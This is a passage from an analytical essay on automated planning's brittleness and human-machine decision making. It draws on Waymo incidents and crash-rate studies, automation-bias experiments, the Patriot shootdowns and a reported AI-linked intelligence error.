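The system also has to act on the facts it has. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, describes an empty Waymo car that approached a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, in April 2026. The software detected that the water might be too deep, but the car slowed down without stopping. If the account is right, this was a failure of relevance, because the system had the fact it needed.

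Dreyfus was probably wrong that common sense depends on an endless list of rules, but a model of an open environment will still omit something. How often the omission matters depends partly on where the designers let the system operate. After the San Antonio incident, Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas.

### Can a planner detect its own mistake?

A planner can detect that its model is wrong without identifying what the model left out. In execution monitoring, the planner predicts what should be true after each step and compares the prediction with what happens. Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described such a system for the mobile robot Shakey in 1972.

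Suppose an ambulance should cross the bridge within four minutes. After six minutes it is still on the near bank, so the monitor reports a mismatch. Even without a rule about police closures, the planner can mark the bridge as unusable and send every later crew by the ring road.

Replanning can work surprisingly well. In 2004 FF-Replan, a program by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, won a competition for planning under uncertainty. It used the probabilities only to pick each action's most likely result, planned as if that result were certain, and planned again whenever something else happened. This method is poor when the first mistake is irreversible. The crew stuck at the bridge, for example, has already lost six minutes, which may be too long for its patient.

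A monitor can also compare only what it measures. One that tracked only the bacteria in MYCIN's cholera patient would report success even as the patient died. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until it was about to lose, so a monitor tracking that estimate would have raised the alarm too late.

Some systems instead score how far each new case differs from their training data and raise an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to do this reliably in every setting, though it is possible under some realistic conditions. The task is harder when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 emergency calls are unfamiliar, it will catch 90 of the 100 and raise 495 false alarms. About 85 per cent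 of its alarms will be false, and staff who check them all will have less time for other work.

Waymo's recent recalls show how hard it can be to fix even a known weakness. Some of its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove past them. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix this. However, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began investigating whether the fix had failed. Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March.

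The company had similar trouble with roadworks. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars then entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

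These repeated failures are better evidence of brittleness than the first ones, because by then the company knew what to look for. Another recall followed a collision with a less obvious cause. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from view.

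These incidents don't establish a failure rate, though. Head Topics counts at least 13 entries into closed construction zones in five weeks, but a rate would also require the number of zones the cars avoided. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would need their rate.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he had doubts about the new system. The satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

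Petrov's case fits the argument, because he used a belief about how wars start that the software did not represent. But he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that opened with five missiles. People can also miss what their own system shows them, as the crew of the Vincennes did less than five years later.

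People can also do harm by overriding a machine that is working properly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically and sent water to the reactor. The operators cut the flow because a misleading gauge led them to believe there was already too much water, and part of the core melted. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm also did worse than the algorithm, so a person's feeling that a case is exceptional is often wrong.

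Famous rescues are a poor guide to how often people improvise successfully, because successes are more likely than failures to become famous. Suppose people face 1,000 situations that nobody trained them for, and prevent disaster in 200. If 30 per cent of the rescues become well known but only 2 per cent of the failures do, the public will hear about 60 rescues and 16 failures. People will then seem to succeed 79 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

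Experiments avoid this problem by counting everyone who took part. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. One scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty radiologists missed it, and most of those had looked straight at it. The experiment may exaggerate how often doctors miss something important, because the gorilla was harmless and irrelevant to their task, but it shows that experts can overlook a large departure from what they expect.

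A flight simulator study the same year came closer to real emergencies. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots on events they practise regularly, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an event began as it did in training. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots, which suggests that skilled people can be brittle even on problems they have practised.

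### The break-even point

Even if people cope better with surprises than machines do, whether people should make the decisions also depends on how often surprises happen and how well people and machines perform the rest of the time.

Let p be the share of cases that fall outside the machine's model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine fails in 3 per cent of the cases inside its model and 80 per cent of those outside it. A person fails in 10 per cent and 40 per cent of the same cases. Their overall failure rates are

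machine: 0.03(1 − p) + 0.80p

person: 0.10(1 − p) + 0.40p.

The two are equal when 0.07(1 − p) = 0.40p, which gives p = 0.07/0.47, or about 15 per cent.

| Cases outside the model | Machine fails | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| 15% | 14.6% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 19.0% |

If one case in twenty is a surprise, the person still fails much more often overall, despite handling surprises twice as well. The gap in the argument is that its first four steps could all be true in a city where the machine is the better choice.

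Time pressure can move the break-even point. If a short deadline raises the person's failure rates to 20 per cent for ordinary cases and 60 per cent for surprises, while the machine's stay the same, the machine does better as long as fewer than 46 per cent of cases are surprises.

An imperfect warning system can also help a great deal. Suppose the machine uses the invented detector from earlier and switches to a cautious plan after every alarm. The cautious plan fails in 40 per cent of unfamiliar cases and, because it is slow, in 20 per cent of ordinary ones. The machine's failure rate then drops from 80 to 44 per cent in unfamiliar cases, while false alarms raise it from 3 to just under 4 per cent in ordinary ones. The break-even point rises from 15 to about 61 per cent. In this example, the machine's ability to detect omissions in its model therefore matters far more than whether the model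 has any.

These calculations treat all failures as equally bad. If a failure in an unfamiliar case does k times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, the break-even point satisfies 0.07(1 − p) = 0.40kp. With k = 10, the person becomes the better choice once unfamiliar cases make up more than 1.7 per cent of the total. With k = 100, the threshold falls to about 0.17 per cent. For a nuclear early-warning system, k is probably high, so a person could be the right choice even though people make more mistakes in ordinary cases.

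It is hard to show that surprises are this rare. If none of the last 300 cases fell outside the model, the true share of surprises could still be 1 per cent, because at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing none in 300 cases. Ruling out a share of 0.17 per cent with the same confidence would take about 1,700 consecutive cases without a surprise. Even then, the estimate would apply only if future cases resembled past ones.

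### What driverless cars' crash records show

City streets are an open environment, and Waymo's cars have driven on them long enough to be compared with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did on the same types of road in the same places (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for the Waymo cars.

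An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of driverless crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this count, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

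IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million, compared with about 4 per million for people. Allowing only for chance, and assuming the crashes were independent, the reduction is between about 59 and 75 per cent. The cars' crash rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where they had driven much less.

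Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The human rate is based on police figures, which Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this correction at 32 per cent. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be more than 70 per cent.

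One objection is that new cars full of sensors should do better than an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

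The injury figures have a more serious weakness, because driverless cars often travel empty and an empty car has no passengers to hurt. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes above a minimum level of severity. Someone was injured in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. This affects the IIHS comparison of all police-reportable crashes much less, since a damaged car counts whether or not anyone is inside.

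The comparisons also leave out freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles for a comparison of deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would have been only about three deaths if people had driven the same distance.

Driverless cars also crash in different ways. In Jang's data, a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes involved one car turning across another's path, or no other vehicle. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they were hit from behind.

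A good record for one company's cars is not evidence about another's. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software from Autoware Universe, a different driving system, in simulated traffic. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The simulation gave it the true positions of everything around it, so poor sensors did not cause the crashes.

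Crash records can also omit the failures that make a system seem strange. The three cars that entered the construction zone near Burlingame hit nobody, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both that this rate is falling and that the state banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". A car that rarely crashes on ordinary streets can still endanger road workers, so a regulator deciding about freeways needs to know how often driverless cars and human drivers each enter closed lanes.

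## Do a person and a machine together decide better than either alone?

A dispatcher may know that a bridge has closed, and route-planning software can compare thousands of routes that avoid it. Together they should do better than either could alone, but this depends on how they divide the work and whether the dispatcher can tell good advice from bad before the deadline.

### Proposals for dividing the work

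In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared people with machines in a report on American air traffic control. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and that machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers still use this comparison, known as "Fitts's list", to justify giving each task to whichever side does it better.

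Parts of the list are out of date. Fitts and his colleagues also said people had a better long-term memory for relevant facts than machines, but participants in the DASH-3 trial often misremembered a 20-page briefing. The list also leaves out the work of coordination, such as the 20 minutes an officer spent checking each plan that CADET had drafted in two minutes.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers could automate each stage to a different degree. Their ten-level scale for decisions includes these steps:

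| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" advises caution about high levels of automation for risky decisions, except where a person would have no time to respond. A deadline can also remove the difference between levels. At level 6, the machine gives a person a limited time to veto its plan before it acts, while at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. If a dispatcher needs 60 seconds to check a plan but has 30 seconds to veto it, level 6 works much like level 7.

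Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, argued in 2014 that people should do more of the work as uncertainty grows. In her scheme, automation is best suited to practised skills, such as holding an aircraft level, and least suited to expert judgement in unfamiliar situations.

The rule needs a narrow reading of "uncertainty". A planner can deal well with a bridge that is jammed 20 per cent of the time, because it can include that probability in its calculations. People are more likely to help when the planner's model leaves out something important, but its output may not show that such a case is uncertain.

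"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who therefore get the hardest cases and less practice. Suppose planning software takes over 990 of a dispatcher's 1,000 monthly cases. The dispatcher is left with only ten cases a month to practice on, and they are the ones the designers could not automate.

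Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch a reliable machine attentively for long. If they check its answers by working out their own, they lose the time the machine was supposed to save.

### Automation bias

Designers often leave the final choice to a person to protect against brittleness. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, tested this safeguard with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who replanned simulated flights using one of three programs. The simplest program calculated the consequences of a route the user sketched, such as fuel use. The second could also find a route within limits the user set, for example on turbulence. The third had all these functions and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

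In some cases the suggestion was poor. According to a 2004 paper by Cummings, 40 per cent of the pilots who reviewed one such suggestion chose the inferior plan, although the display contained information that should have warned them. These results first appeared in Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

An early suggestion also affected how people assessed the situation and the alternatives, so a reviewer who has already seen the suggestion is not an independent check. Suppose 5 per cent of a planner's suggestions are dangerous. If a reviewer working independently would miss 10 per cent of these, 0.5 per cent of all suggestions would be dangerous and get through. If seeing the suggestion first makes the reviewer miss 40 per cent, the figure rises to 2 per cent.

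People can also miss a problem because the machine has not reported it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without it.

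Adding a second person may not help. In a follow-up study, two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events the computer had failed to report.

The effect seems smaller in medicine. In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors working alone got 20 per cent of such cases wrong, the advice would raise this to about 25 per cent.

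### What happens on average

Most advice is right, so people may gain more from the good advice than they lose from the bad. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that tested people alone, a machine alone and the two together. It expressed each of the 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

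The combinations did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 74 per cent of people working alone. But the combinations did worse than whichever side was better alone:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better side alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
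| People better than the machine | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. The person can then correct the machine's mistakes but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The combined error rate is

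e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

A person who reviews a machine's decisions improves the result only if ce is greater than f(1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. If the person corrects half of the errors and the machine is wrong 27 per cent of the time, the person can spoil up to 18 per cent of its right answers and still help. If the machine is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, that limit drops to 0.5 per cent, so the person must be much more selective about overruling it.

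Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI.

The reviewers could have added more if they had known when to believe the AI and when to believe themselves. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, though they did not test this directly.

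Comparing a combination with whichever of the person or the machine scored higher is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from chance. A planner overrates the option that looks best for the same reason. If people and a machine are equally good, and each average score has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, the higher score will be about 0.08 too high on average. This could account for a third of a gap of 0.23, but the effect shrinks when one side is clearly better, so it can hardly explain the loss of 0.54 when the machine was ahead.

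A newer analysis found the same pattern with generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent interval −0.52 to −0.18).

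Only 171 of the comparisons could support the second result, because most experiments had not measured how the AI performed alone. The agents may also have missed studies or misread numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

Assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance may work better than asking the person to judge the machine's answer. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments divided the task this way, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be chance. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with significantly better results. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so this does not establish that the division caused the improvement.

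These averages also weight every point of performance equally. A supervisor who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could still be valuable by preventing a rare disaster, as in the earlier break-even calculation. Most of the experiments were not designed to measure that benefit.

### What a deadline does to reliance

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a 2009 conference paper by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, examined people planning missile strikes. Sixteen participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could do it by hand or ask a computer for a plan, which always obeyed the rules but was usually not the best available.

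In one scenario, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities. Participants then had 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of making more calls to the automation were twice as high in this scenario (95 per cent interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance and the sequences of actions people used did not change significantly.

Participants with the new orders had less time, but they also had to plan twice, which would give them more reason to ask the computer even without a tight deadline. With only 16 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a change in strategy.

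Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best score in the pressured scenario came from someone who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved it by changing a pair of assignments.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), a later study, better isolated the effect of the deadline. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following written rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's advice scored 0.70 on average.

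In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work with or without timers on the screen. Some saw the advice immediately, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

| | No timer: score | No timer: seconds per puzzle | No timer: faulty advice followed | Timer: score | Timer: seconds per puzzle | Timer: faulty advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
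| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

The timer made people who saw the advice first much more likely to follow it when it was faulty. But their average score dropped by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without advice. Relying more on the machine was therefore a reasonable response to the deadline, even though people copied more of its mistakes.

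The figures for faulty advice also overstate the harm, because they include medicines that were acceptable but not the best. Some people may have reached the same answer without relying on the AI.

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants by how often they followed faulty advice. The half who followed it less often scored higher than both the AI and people without advice. The other half did not clearly beat the AI under time pressure. The difference between the halves is partly a matter of definition, since following faulty advice lowers a person's score. But people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten, so the difference was not just chance.

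In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the researchers had each participant work both with and without a timer. The timer did not clearly increase reliance on faulty advice. People who had worked against the clock tended to keep working the same way after the timer was removed. A dispatcher might similarly carry habits from a busy hour into a quiet one.

Deadlines can also make people rely less on advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. One explanation that fits both studies is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have, whether it is their own or the machine's.

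### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April they destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In a summary published in 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that Patriot missile crews had too little information from the rest of the air-defence network. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

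That approach made more sense against a heavy missile attack, which might leave no time for checking. In this war, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had detected every missile and mistaken only one aircraft mission in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms and nine real ones. A crew could therefore be right to trust the software during a missile attack but not when many friendly aircraft were flying.

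A British inquiry published in 2004 examined the loss of the Tornado, which the Patriot software had classified as a missile designed to home in on radar. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had trained mainly to recognise threats, not false alarms.

The crew had little time to decide because they believed a missile was heading for them. The inquiry concluded that, if they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed. Waiting would have been a serious risk if the missile had been real.

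The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. An approval button alone would have done little to protect the Tornado's crew, because the people who fired already believed the software. This was almost the reverse of the problem on the Vincennes, where the computer had the correct altitude but the crew believed something else.

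### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence produced with AI had almost led the US military to board a Chinese ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence reportedly circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, and described the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

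Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst with a special operations command used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the operation.

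The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon and the command involved did not respond to CNN. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system. Three senators later asked for official investigations, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failures.

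The machine's share of the blame is uncertain. A summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes it to the chatbot making it up. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the exchange whether the chatbot invented the conclusion or the analyst asked a leading question and ignored a warning in the answer.

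Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, says the case looks like textbook automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it does not explain why commanders acted on the report. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders did not know AI had produced it and trusted it as ordinary intelligence from a colleague. A label showing where the conclusion came from might have led someone to check it sooner.

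People caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. This is some evidence that supervision can work, but one reported success can't show how often it does. CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

### The Minab strike

The senators also asked about a US strike in Minab, Iran, that hit an elementary school on the first day of the war. Keating reports that it killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and that outdated data was the likely cause. The role of Maven, the US military's AI system for command and targeting, is still in question.

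If the data was out of date, a human reviewer using the same data could have approved the target too. US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours each, and would help only if the reviewers had a newer source to check against.

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

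### Showing the advice later

In the timed puzzles, asking people for their own answer first lowered the share of faulty advice they followed from 59 to 44 per cent. But it added 14 seconds per puzzle, and the increase in the average score, from 0.74 to 0.76, was too small to distinguish from chance.

Whether the delay matters depends on the kind of deadline. In 20 minutes, a person who sees the advice first can complete about 29 puzzles and earn 21.7 points, while a person who answers first can complete about 22 and earn 16.6. Showing the advice immediately is therefore much better when cases are waiting in a queue. If there is only one case and a minute to decide, there is time for either method.

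Answering first may be worth the delay for people who tend to copy faulty advice. It raised their score on hard timed puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test. With a planner that takes two minutes to run, as RAID did, the commander could avoid the delay by writing down a first choice while it was calculating.

### Offering several options

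Showing people several options lets them compare, but options from one planner may all contain the same mistake. If the planner's map is outdated, for example, every route it lists may use a closed bridge.

A second opinion from another source avoids some of this. In 2024 Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, but also rejected more good advice. The second opinion raised both c and f in the earlier formula, so it would help most when the machine is often wrong.

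Another choice is whether the machine should give people instructions. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. One display showed pilots where the ice was, and another gave instructions for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had been given instructions.

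### Letting people set the limits

A person can also guide the planner before it produces any advice. A dispatcher who knows the bridge is closed might need ten seconds to tell the planner to avoid it. The planner would then apply the rule to every plan, so nobody would have to check whether each of hundreds of finished plans used the bridge.

The dispatcher could also require one crew to stay on the far bank, to make up for an objective that counts only current journey times. The machine then does the search, and the person contributes knowledge that its model leaves out.

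So far, there is stronger evidence that working with a machine improves people's understanding than that it improves results. In 2012 Andrew Clare, Cummings and colleagues let people adjust the priorities of a program that planned routes for several unmanned vehicles. People who could combine several priorities were more aware of the situation and had more spare mental capacity than those who could choose only one at a time, but mission performance did not differ significantly.

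The method also depends on someone thinking of the right limit in time and on the planner being able to represent it. A dispatcher who has not heard that a bridge is closed cannot tell the planner to avoid it.
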